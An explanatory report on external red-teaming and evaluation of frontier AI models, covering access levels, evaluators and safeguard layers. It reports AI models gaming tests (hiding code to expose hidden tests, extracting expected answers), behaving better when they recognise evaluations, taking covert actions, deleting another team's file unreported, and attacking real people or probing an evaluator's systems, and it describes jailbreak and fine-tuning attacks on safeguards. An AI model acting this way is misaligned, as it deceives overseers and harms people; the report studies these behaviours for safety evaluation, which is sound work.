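# What external red-teaming of frontier AI systems needs in access, time and money

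## What external red-teaming is and when it is meaningful

In external red-teaming, people outside an AI company test its most capable models, often called frontier models, by trying to defeat their safeguards, bring out dangerous abilities or make them misbehave. The abilities that get the most attention are helping with biological weapons, helping with cyberattacks and, in AI agents, acting against their developers' wishes. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all use outside testers and cite the results when they explain why a release is safe. Those results can come from weeks of skilled work with deep access or from a few hours with a chat window, and readers can't tell which if a company says only that outsiders tested the model.

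External evaluators are the people or organisations who do external red-teaming. An engagement is one agreed piece of that work, with its own scope, access, dates and publication terms.

### Red-teaming and its neighbours

The term "red-teaming" comes from military and security practice. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) adopts an older definition, "a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities" in a plan, an organisation or a technical system, usually by a team that thinks like an attacker. In one example from *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), testers of the DALL-E image generators got sexually explicit pictures past the filters by using "visual synonyms", descriptions of harmless things that look like forbidden ones.

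Capability evaluation measures what a model can do, whether or not anyone attacks it. For instance, the evaluator METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task (in human working time) that the model can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%.

Safeguard testing measures how well the safeguards around a model withstand attack. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how the UK's AI Security Institute attacked the safeguards on GPT-5.5 and found a universal jailbreak, a single pattern of attack that drew forbidden cyber content from the model on all the malicious queries OpenAI had supplied. This is red-teaming with a fixed target. The safeguards must be on because the test measures whether the model refuses, whereas evaluators measuring capability want them off because refusals would spoil the results.

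In expert probing, specialists try a model on problems from their own work and judge how useful it is. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how a panel of specialists tested ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 on their own biological scenarios. They used a helpful-only model, a version without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, and scored how much it would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice.

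Auditing checks a developer's claims and practices against evidence or a standard, and may involve no attack. A small example is the review of gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI published for anyone to download and modify. OpenAI had used training to try to make the model as dangerous as possible, to see what a malicious user might achieve. Few outside groups could afford to repeat that training, so reviewers instead spent several weeks examining OpenAI's methods and results, and OpenAI changed its final procedure in response to their comments.

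In practice, one engagement often combines two or three of these kinds of work, and people outside the field tend to call all of it red-teaming.

### The evaluators

METR is a non-profit that measures how much AI agents can do on their own and what risks follow. Apollo Research specialises in studying scheming, a model's covert pursuit of goals its developers did not intend. Transluce is a non-profit laboratory that builds tools for examining how models behave.

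The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a directorate of the British science department and describes itself as the first state-backed organisation of its kind. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release, but points out that it has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. This weakness became visible in September 2026, when *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that the two companies would keep new models from AISI.

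Its American counterpart is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

### From fifty experts to a standing section

OpenAI has used outside red-teamers since DALL-E 2 in 2022, but its testing of GPT-4 set the pattern. In August 2022, the month the model finished training, the company began recruiting experts in fields such as chemistry, cybersecurity, nuclear risk, law and education, and more than 50 took part. They worked on early versions of the model, some with few protections, and OpenAI added protections and tested again in rounds. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* says that the group leaned towards highly educated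 people with ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that this probably shaped which risks they noticed. Separately, the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, ran a preliminary test of whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help, and found that it probably could not yet.

Little visible activity followed for more than a year, at least at METR. The list of evaluations in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* has one entry for March 2023, covering GPT-4 and Claude, and the next is for GPT-4o in August 2024. From then to September 2026, it has eleven reports made in partnership with a developer and three on Chinese models that METR tested without the companies' involvement.

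Over the same period, outside testing became a regular part of system cards, where developers describe a new model's tests and risks. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) lists the red-teamers' names. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside assessors of its o3 model had received early checkpoints (versions saved before training ended) and the final launch candidates. In its entry for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI cites Apollo's scheming tests and METR's autonomy tests in the o1 system card.

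### One engagement from start to finish

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR (2026) published that June, passed through nearly every stage an engagement can have.

Scoping determines what the testers will look for. Ahmad and colleagues recommend pairing each area of testing with a starting hypothesis about who could harm whom, and how. METR chose to focus on what Sol could do rather than what it was inclined to do, because it judged that the risk of a catastrophic loss of control is still limited more by capability than by inclination.

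The contract was a standard non-disclosure agreement that gave OpenAI's communications and legal team the right to review and approve the published text. OpenAI gave METR API access to the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, along with the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before an answer. OpenAI also supplied a guide to running the model in its coding agent, Codex, and updated answers to a risk questionnaire.

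Next the evaluators fit their tests to the model. METR ran its standing suite of software tasks through a scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated steps so it can act as an agent. Choosing a scaffold is partly a matter of elicitation, the work of getting a model to show the most it can do. Elicitation can change results a lot. When AISI raised the limit in one set of cyber tests from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text a model processes), performance rose by up to 59% and had not levelled off, so even the higher score was a lower bound on capability.

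The Sol engagement ran into trouble during analysis. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested on that scaffold. In one task it hid code in its interim submissions to expose the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. When METR counted cheating as failure, the time horizon was about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Dropping the affected attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR treated none of these figures as a robust measurement. It still judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research, but it based that judgment on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the general trend in capabilities.

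OpenAI reviewed METR's work before publication. They had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR says it changed no conclusions as a result of the review. A year earlier, the review for GPT-5 had led to some text being cut. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, listed the cuts: details of a checklist OpenAI had answered, some long extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report. He wrote that none of them affected the conclusions.

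After the report, the developer fixes the problems and the fix is retested. Safeguard testing illustrates this stage better than capability measurement, which leaves little to patch. OpenAI strengthened DALL-E's filters against visual synonyms before release, and its *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* credits testing by CAISI and AISI with "concrete improvements in our systems". Retesting matters because a patch can block the reported prompt but miss similar ones.

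### What developers want from outsiders

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are frontier developers, distinguishes three purposes of outside assessment in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). The first is confirmation, in which outsiders check the developer's own tests by rerunning them or by reviewing the method and reasoning. The second is robustness, in which they apply different methods, including adversarial testing, to see whether the safety conclusion still holds. The third is supplementation, in which they provide skills or staff the developer lacks, such as biosecurity specialists.

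On this view, outside assessments "complement – but do not replace" internal safety work. The argument is partly persuasive, because internal teams know their systems best, few outside groups can do rigorous work of this kind, and exact replication may require trade secrets or infrastructure that a company cannot safely share. These reasons show that internal testing must continue, but not that the developer should decide how much outside testing is enough. The Forum leaves that decision to developers, who engage assessors at the times and depths they think most informative, even though a company under pressure to release has an interest in limiting outside testing.

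The Forum acknowledges that the results of adversarial testing depend heavily on the testers' skill, and that the most dangerous attacks may be discovered only after release. It also lists treating a lack of evidence for a risk as evidence that there is no risk among the common errors in safety reasoning.

### Three conditions

An engagement is meaningful when the test would probably have found the problem if it existed (sensitivity), outsiders have reason to believe the report (credibility), and the result arrives in time to change a decision (timeliness). Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns of similar problems with the newest arrangements, where evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

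Sensitivity matters most when the testers find nothing. A working jailbreak is its own proof, since the developer can run it again. A clean result is worth only as much as the test's power to produce a different one. Suppose the prior chance that a model has some dangerous ability is p, the test detects the ability with probability s when it is there, and the test never raises a false alarm. After a clean result the chance that the ability is there is

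p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)].

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous capability. If a test finds nothing, that chance falls to about 2% if the test catches nine cases in ten, but only to 15% if it catches three in ten. A reader told only "no dangerous capability found" can't tell which test was used. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, argue for deeper access largely because it reduces such false negatives. They add that more time and context also reduce false positives, where evaluators overstate a danger.

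Nobody knows s for a real engagement, but evaluators can look for signs that it is low. Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform when high scores might block its deployment, and the model answered correctly almost every time. But in 52% of those samples, and in none of the comparison samples, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs that the model recognised an alignment test. The correct answers are therefore weaker evidence of how the model behaves when it doesn't recognise a test. Other evidence can raise the estimate of s. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning suggested the model was not deliberately underperforming, and that OpenAI's answers to the checklist made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading.

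The credibility of external red-teaming depends on who could have altered or suppressed the findings, and on whether anyone can check them. In the Sol report, METR says that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Readers can still trust METR's account of the review, but they would be relying on METR's reputation rather than on the terms of the engagement.

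Whether a test is timely depends on which decision its result is supposed to inform. For most of this history, that decision was the public release. METR sent OpenAI its interim report on GPT-5 on 1 August 2025, six days before the model came out, which left OpenAI room to do little more than delay the release or add a safeguard. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that even a prompt test of the final checkpoint comes too late for some of the worst risks, because a company may use a model internally long before it sells access. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) likewise says that risks emerge earlier, during development. That is part of the case for placing evaluators inside the companies. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) reports that OpenAI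 signed agreements with four assessors for a first phase of this in November 2026.

### Two hard cases

Suppose a developer gives an evaluator full access, including to the model's internals and a helpful-only version, but only for two days. This is realistic, since Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Evaluators who arrive with a finished test suite and compatible software can run it and report a score. They will struggle to read enough transcripts to catch cheating of the kind Sol showed, repair broken tasks and rerun them, or train the model further to see what it might be hiding. Any jailbreak they find is still valid evidence, even if they find it on the first morning. If they find nothing, they can report that these particular tests found nothing, but however open the access was, the tests would not be sensitive enough to support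 a claim that the ability is absent.

An evaluator with unlimited time but only the public interface is poorly placed to measure dangerous capabilities, because safeguards hide what the model can do and usage limits may keep the evaluator from gathering enough samples. This arrangement is close to ideal for testing the safeguards themselves. Ahmad and colleagues observe that only the released system has the full set of protections, including the monitoring and enforcement that catch misuse after the fact, and a malicious customer faces exactly the same barriers. The findings are also highly credible, since the evaluator needs no confidentiality agreement and others can try the same attacks. They come too late to inform the decision to release, though the developer can still patch the system or restrict it. They also become outdated, because companies keep changing their models and filters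 after launch, and an attack that failed in March may work in June.

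## Access to the model

The value of a clean test result depends partly on how much of the model the testers could access. A language model turns a prompt into numbers, passes them through many layers of calculation, and scores every possible next token. It then picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The calculations use billions of fixed numbers, called weights, that were set during training. An ordinary customer sees only the output text, and often just a summary of the chain of thought, but external evaluators can ask for more access.

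Charnock and colleagues distinguish black-box, grey-box and white-box access. With black-box access, evaluators send prompts and read outputs. Grey-box access also lets them see part of the model's internals and change them in some ways. White-box access lets them see and change all of the internals. Even black-box access can go well beyond what customers get, because evaluators may be given a helpful-only version of the model.

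### What each kind of access is for

The table lists the main items in this taxonomy, with the test that each makes possible and the error it removes or reduces.

| Access | Level | Test it makes possible | Error it reduces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only version | Black-box | Measuring dangerous abilities without refusals in the way | Taking a refusal for inability |
| Filters switched off | Black-box | Testing the model apart from the software that screens its inputs and outputs | Crediting the model with caution that comes from a filter |
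| Raw chain of thought | Black-box | Checking how the model reached its answer | Missing deliberate underperformance, or counting cheating as skill |
| Earlier checkpoints | Black-box | Comparing behaviour before and after a stage of training | Missing a tendency that later training has hidden |
| Log-probabilities | Grey-box | Calculating how likely the model was to give an answer | Missing rare outputs that a small sample doesn't contain |
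| Fine-tuning | Grey-box | Training the model further on the evaluators' own examples | Missing abilities that safety training has suppressed but not removed |
| Activations | Grey-box to read, white-box to change | Looking for internal signs of deception or test recognition | Trusting good behaviour that appears only under test |

Evaluators usually need both the helpful-only version of the model and the ability to turn off its filters. Filters are separate programs, so they can still block answers from a model without safety training. If a filter blocks a helpful-only model's answer about a pathogen, the evaluators have tested the filter and still don't know what the model could have told them.

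A log-probability is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to a token. Adding these up gives the log-probability of a whole answer:

log p(answer) = Σ log p(token | prompt and earlier tokens).

If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, evaluators who collect 100 answers will almost certainly miss it. With access to the model's log-probabilities, they can calculate the probability of that answer directly. This works best for short answers. When a model reasons for pages or takes hundreds of steps as an agent, it can reach the same result in too many ways for evaluators to add up the probability of each.

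Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on new examples. Evaluators might fine-tune a model on a few dozen worked answers to questions it normally refuses, then check whether it answers other questions of that kind.

Activations are the intermediate numbers that the model's layers produce as it runs. Evaluators can use them to train a probe, a simple classifier that estimates, for example, whether the model is treating a conversation as a test. With white-box access, they can also steer the model by altering its activations while it runs to strengthen or weaken a pattern. White-box access also includes gradients, which show how a small change to any internal number would change the output. Evaluators can use gradients to search for attacks automatically.

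### Three access levels

Charnock and colleagues combine these items into three access levels. Each level also covers what the developer tells the evaluators and how much time they get, which is at least 20 business days.

- AL1 is black-box access, including helpful-only versions, earlier checkpoints, raw chains of thought and control over the filters. They suggest it for minor updates and for new models that pose low systemic risk.
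- AL2 adds fine-tuning, log-probabilities, a choice of sampling method and a view of how the filters respond. They suggest it for models with significant jumps in capability.
- AL3 adds full access to activations, gradients and filters, and lets evaluators define what further training rewards. They suggest it for step changes in capability when the decision to deploy depends on the results, or when privacy tools can make such access safe.

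Companies that sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice agree to give external evaluators "appropriate" access, but the Code doesn't define the word. The levels are an attempt to interpret it. Charnock and colleagues match one level to each of the Code's three standards (best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods) and consider AL2 clearly within reach for frontier companies today.

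The scheme's dividing lines are based largely on public records of what companies had already done. OpenAI, for example, had at various times offered outsiders fine-tuning and log-probabilities, so these count as the state of the art. Relying on current practice keeps the scheme realistic, but it means the scheme can't be used to judge whether that practice is good enough.

The taxonomy also treats reading activations as a grey-box method but leaves it out of the list for AL2. Evaluators with AL2 access could therefore fine-tune a model but not check whether it recognises a test without saying so. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study from the British defence think tank RUSI, uses the same three levels but puts the raw chain of thought in AL2. A promise of "AL1 access" could therefore cover the model's reasoning under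 the taxonomy but not under RUSI's version, so contracts need to list the specific items of access.

### The argument for deeper access

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which works on AI auditing, argues that black-box tests are losing their value for risks such as deception. Together with the work of Charnock and colleagues, it supports an argument that runs roughly as follows:

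1. A clean result supports a release only if the test would probably have found the problem.
2. Evaluators who can only send prompts will miss some problems, because they can try only a tiny share of the possible prompts.
3. Models increasingly recognise tests, and some behave better when they do.
4. Evaluators who can use the internals or train the model further will catch some of what prompts miss.
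5. Developers can provide this access at an acceptable risk.
6. So developers should provide it when a clean result is part of their case for release.

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, point out that there are vastly more possible strings of 20 tokens than particles in the universe, so evaluators can't test them all. Attackers can't either, but a popular model has millions of users who can keep trying for as long as it is on sale, while evaluators may have a few people and a few weeks. Few people would dispute the size of this search problem or the need for sensitive tests, but they disagree about how much deeper access adds and what it puts at risk.

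### Evidence from altering the model

Che and colleagues compared attacks that use only prompts with attacks that alter a model's activations or weights. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model whose weights Meta had published, and applied eight "unlearning" methods, which are training meant to erase knowledge of biology that could help someone make a weapon. They saved each method's model at eight points in training and added one model that other researchers had released, for a total of 65 versions. They attacked every version with five methods that used prompts and six that altered activations or weights, then used a multiple-choice test to measure how much of the knowledge came back.

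The most successful unlearning method cut the share of questions the model answered correctly from 70% to 26%, about what guessing among four options would give. The best prompt-based attack raised this only to 28%, so evaluators with black-box access could reasonably have concluded that the knowledge was gone. But the best tampering attack raised it to 66%.

The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt-based attack on 64 of the 65 versions. The fine-tuning took at most 16 training steps and 128 examples. That is very little training for teaching a model biology, so most of the knowledge had probably survived the unlearning. Researchers at AISI also ran prompt-based attacks that they kept secret from their co-authors, and fine-tuning matched or beat those on 60 of the 65 versions.

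This is good evidence that prompts can miss knowledge a model still has. It is weaker evidence about frontier models, because every version came from one small model and the test used multiple-choice questions, whereas many of the abilities that worry evaluators involve long tasks with tools. Tampering also did not make prompt-based tests redundant. Adding the tampering results to predictions of each model's worst result under prompt-based attack improved the correlation only from 0.77 to 0.83.

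The meaning of a successful fine-tuning test also depends on who can fine-tune the model. If a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can fine-tune it, and the test reproduces a real attack. If the weights stay on the company's servers and customers can't fine-tune the model, the same result may overstate what a malicious customer could extract. Che and colleagues regard it as a cautious estimate that errs on the high side. That is a sensible basis for a safety margin, but a developer could fairly object if evaluators reported it as the danger from ordinary use.

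### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. It matters most in tests of how a model tends to behave, since a model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test would pass them.

Signs of evaluation awareness have become much more common. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025), a researcher at Apollo, put the rate at 1–2% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for experimental models in reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results. Some models searched their test environment for files with names like "grader.py". A year later, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Evaluation awareness also reduced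 Apollo's confidence in its result for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

These figures don't form a single trend because they come from different tests with different counting methods. A model may consider whether it is being tested without concluding that it is, and even if it reaches that conclusion, it may not act differently. To find out whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, testers have to alter that recognition and observe how the model behaves.

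Apollo and OpenAI edited the chain of thought of OpenAI's o3 model to measure how reasoning about being tested affected its behaviour. When they removed such reasoning, the rate of covert actions, such as hiding information from the user, rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted it in another comparison, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. So this reasoning accounted for some of o3's good behaviour, though the model acted covertly fairly often either way. The experiment required permission to edit the chain of thought. Evaluators with ordinary black-box access can only read it, even when they are given the raw version.

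Reading a model's reasoning may also miss most cases in which it recognises a test. Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, cited by Apollo Research, used probes and a tool that turns activations into text. It found signs of unspoken test recognition in 6.5% of cases, but explicit mentions in only 0.8%. Outside evaluators with the raw chain of thought but no access to activations would have seen only the lower figure. Written reasoning may also become less useful. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that let AISI monitor models are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

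*Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) found that simple linear probes on the activations of an open model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, could separate test prompts from prompts typical of real use. This shows that the information is present in the model, but the model may not use it when deciding how to act. Steering can help to test whether it does. When Anthropic weakened the internal patterns linked to test recognition in Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some kinds of misaligned behaviour increased. However, suppressing one pattern can disturb others, which might explain some of the increase.

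Apollo Research concludes that evaluators should have access to activations by default whenever they have reason to suspect that a model recognizes it is being tested or is deliberately underperforming. If a developer uses steering in its own tests, Apollo wants external evaluators to have an equivalent control. The developer could provide a switch that weakens the relevant activation pattern without revealing the model's internals. Evaluators would then have to trust that the developer had found the right pattern, so ideally they would have enough access to check.

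Evaluators can also make their tests harder for a model to recognise, even without access to its internals. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed four models in a simulated AI company as research assistants and tested whether they would sabotage safety research. They also examined whether the models could tell these scenarios from real deployment, which helps to show how far to trust good behaviour in the tests. To make tests realistic, evaluators need to know how the developer uses the model. They also need to keep revising the tests, since a new model may recognise a scenario that its predecessor did not.

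When a model suspects it is being evaluated, good results lose much more of their value as evidence than bad ones. In July 2026, during an AISI cyber test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often used unsound reasoning to conclude that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it acknowledged, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model appears to think that nothing is real.

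### What Gray Swan learned from outside

Outside testers can learn a lot about a frontier model from prompt-based tests, without its developer's help. For example, the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, on 1 December 2026. According to the tracker, Gray Swan's researchers write their own tests, run them on each new model release and publish every result. One of the tracker's 17 benchmarks measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks.

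In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), each model faces 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, crossing a boundary that the agent should respect, or reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

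OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates. Gray Swan lists Gemini 4 Neon, a newer Google model, at 8.0%.

Differences this large are very unlikely to be due to chance, and they are useful to anyone choosing an agent. The tracker also compares 20 models from competing companies on the same tasks, which is rarely possible with separate engagements that have different tests and contract terms. Ordinary customer access is enough for this kind of work because the tracker covers the versions of models that customers use, and because Gray Swan builds the environment and can see what the agent did there without seeing inside the model.

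Black-box access is enough to show that an agent misbehaves. The low scores are harder to interpret, because GPT-6.2 Astra may be reliably honest in its work, or it may recognise these scenarios as tests and take more care in them. To tell which is true, Gray Swan would need to read the model's raw reasoning and activations, or rerun the scenarios while suppressing any recognition of a test. One company also chose the scenarios, and a different set might rank the leading models differently.

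As with other tests through the public interface, the results come too late to inform the release decision and don't show what the models could do without their safeguards.

Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes a stronger claim, that cheating on minor tasks is a sign of worse trouble when the stakes are higher. The benchmark doesn't test this directly, but UK AISI describes a similar case, in which a setup mistake made a cyber test impossible to solve. While trying to cheat, the model ran code on an outside service in an attempt to reach AISI's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert. One case can't establish how often small-scale cheating leads to this. AISI also treats its measured cheating rates as lower bounds, because the AI monitor that looks for cheating may miss some of it. The same caution applies to any low score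 that relies on automated detection.

### Why developers hold back

Developers' main objection is that deeper access could cause the kind of harm external testing is supposed to prevent. A frontier model's weights are the product of an enormous investment, and they are stored in files that someone can copy. A thief could remove the safeguards and run the model indefinitely, and the developer could not recall it. Even a small chance of theft might outweigh a modest improvement in one test.

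In the case closest to an external evaluation, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in February 2023, and the full weights then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent, as Hurel and colleagues recount. They also show that attackers don't need the files. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have used large numbers of automated queries to collect OpenAI's model outputs and train its own model on them. Other researchers have recovered part of a commercial language model through its public interface. Log-probabilities make this easier because they can reveal details such as the model's size and design.

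Helpful-only models carry a more immediate risk. They will help anyone with access to carry out a cyberattack, whether that is a dishonest employee of the evaluator or a criminal with a stolen password. Evaluators are often small organisations, and attackers look for the weakest way in. Hurel and colleagues describe hackers who stole credentials for a chatbot that other companies had connected to their customer databases, then used those credentials to copy large amounts of data.

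Evaluators also keep what they learn after an engagement ends. Someone who has studied one company's filters knows how to get past them and may be working for a rival the following month. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge this risk and add that supervising outsiders takes up the time of staff who may have no experience of doing so.

Evaluators have had security failures of their own. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests after an incident in July. It tightened controls on internet access, introduced live monitoring and reconsidered the design of its tests before resuming most of the work around the start of October. A developer could reasonably ask for similar controls before sharing a more dangerous version of a model. The incident is weaker evidence that outsiders are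 riskier than the companies themselves, since AISI notes that it was one of several across the sector.

Google supported the RUSI study, which drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, including staff from frontier companies. Google would have to grant the access in question, so it has an interest in how readers see the risks. The authors say their views don't necessarily represent Google's, and they argue against blanket restrictions. They also acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical and that many of the examples don't involve evaluators.

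### How to share a model without handing it over

Evaluators seldom need a copy of the weights, which is the best answer to the fear of theft. A developer can keep the model on its own servers and build an interface that lets outsiders fine-tune it, read selected activations or apply steering. LLaMA leaked because Meta had distributed the weight files, which the proposals for closed models don't require.

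An interface gives less protection against someone who reconstructs parts of a model from its outputs, because it supplies those outputs. Developers can make this harder by limiting the number of queries, recording them and giving evaluators only what their tests require. Charnock and colleagues propose similar controls, such as accounts that expire automatically and logs of what each person did, for other kinds of misuse. These would reduce but not remove the danger from a helpful-only model, since a dishonest evaluator could do harm before anyone read the logs.

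Evaluators can work at the developer's offices when they need the most sensitive material. Other industries already protect sensitive material with screened staff, escorts and supervised reading rooms. Some evaluators went further in late 2026 and gained access similar to an employee's.

A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer that runs an agreed program while hiding the data inside it, even from the machine's owner. In principle, an evaluator could send in a test, the developer could send in the model, and only the result would come out. Charnock and colleagues say that such tools probably need to become more efficient at large computations and easier to operate before anyone can rely on them at scale. Existing enclaves, for instance, require all the parties to be online at once.

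Charnock and colleagues conclude that developers can probably manage the risks. This is persuasive for AL2, because companies have already given someone most of the access it includes without a known disaster. OpenAI and Anthropic even gave AISI and its American counterpart details of their safeguards' design and known weaknesses. The case for AL3 relies more on analogy with other industries. When Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026, they knew of no external evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model, so neither the benefits nor the security had been tested in practice. They also suggest that the benefits may outweigh the drawbacks because companies already volunteer for external assessments. That shows companies value the access they give now, but not whether the benefits of giving more would outweigh the drawbacks.

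### Keeping the tests secret

Evaluators also need to keep some information from developers. If a developer obtains the test questions, the questions may end up in the training data, and the next model could score well because it has seen the answers. Gray Swan keeps its test items private for this reason. A developer could also adjust its filters to block the specific attacks in a test but not similar ones. In the experiment by Che and colleagues, AISI's undisclosed attacks similarly let the team check its findings against methods that most members had never seen.

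Evaluators have difficulty keeping their tests secret from the developer of a closed model. Every prompt goes to a computer that the developer or its cloud provider controls, where someone could record it. Deeper access exposes more, because fine-tuning datasets and probes show exactly what the evaluators are looking for. Working at the developer's offices protects the model but requires evaluators to bring their tests there.

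Some security measures make the conflict worse. A detailed log of the evaluators' activity helps the developer detect theft or misuse, but also gives it a copy of the tests. As a compromise, a small security team could read the logs and withhold them from the people who train the model. The developer can also promise to delete the prompts afterwards, although the evaluators could not easily confirm that it had.

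An enclave could protect both sides, since the developer wouldn't see the tests and the evaluators wouldn't see the weights. But to fix the problem, the developer needs to know which prompts succeeded. Evaluators can divide their tests in advance, share the successful attacks from one part, and withhold the other part to check whether the fix works on attacks the developer hasn't seen.

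## Knowledge of the deployed system

Even with complete access to a model, evaluators can't learn from the model alone what people can do with it in practice. Users deal with the model together with the software, settings and staff around it, and these can make the same model more capable or less dangerous.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a product with many parts. A router sends each question to a fast model or a slower reasoning model. A system prompt, which gives standing instructions before the user's first message, shapes the answers. Tools let the model search the web or run code, and a scaffold supports it in longer tasks.

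The protections against biological misuse also have several layers. OpenAI trained the model to refuse requests for help with weapons. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation concerns biology. If it does, a second AI model, the monitor, decides whether the user may see the answer. Automated systems and human reviewers look for accounts to ban. OpenAI has a procedure for fixing weaknesses discovered after launch.

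These layers change what a test result means. On hard prompts from biologists trying to defeat its training, GPT-5's reasoning model answered safely 92.1% of the time. Evaluators who tested the model alone would therefore see about 79 unsafe answers per 1,000 such prompts. In separate tests, the classifier recognised 96% of biology conversations, and the monitor caught 83.8% of the dangerous answers in a deliberately difficult set. If the layers failed independently, they would stop 0.960 × 0.838, or about 80%, of the 79 answers, and about 15 would reach the user.

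The real number could be higher, because an attack that gets past the model may also get past the monitor. It could also be lower, because the monitor's test included attacks that had beaten an earlier version. Evaluators who query only the finished product can count the answers that get through but can't tell which layer stopped the others or how much the protection depends on any one layer.

OpenAI also paid 19 people with doctoral-level training in biology to attack GPT-5 through its API. They reported 46 possible jailbreaks after about 380 hours. OpenAI judged that three of these contained information practically useful for making a weapon, and that the monitor would have blocked all three.

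### One model, two deployments

In June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model as two products. The public got Claude Fable 5, which has classifiers that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier detects one, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. A small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers got Claude Mythos 5, which has the cyber safeguards switched off.

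Evaluators with access only to Fable might wrongly report that this model can't help with a serious cyberattack. Anthropic found that Fable made no progress on its cyber tests when the classifiers blocked requests, but described Mythos 5 as having the strongest cyber abilities of any model in the world. Anyone who obtained the model without its classifiers, by theft or as an approved customer, could use those abilities.

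If the classifiers passed requests to Opus 4.8 instead of blocking them, evaluators could make the less obvious mistake of counting Opus's failures towards Fable's score. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Opus 4.8 can't reason well enough to complete the high-risk requests. Anthropic tells users when Opus has answered, but evaluators who run thousands of automated prompts would have to record those notices and separate the results.

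Suppose the evaluators have access only to Mythos, and it breaks into their test network. If they report that a model on public sale can do this, they overstate the danger from Fable, because an ordinary customer who asks Fable for the same help will get an answer from a weaker model or no answer.

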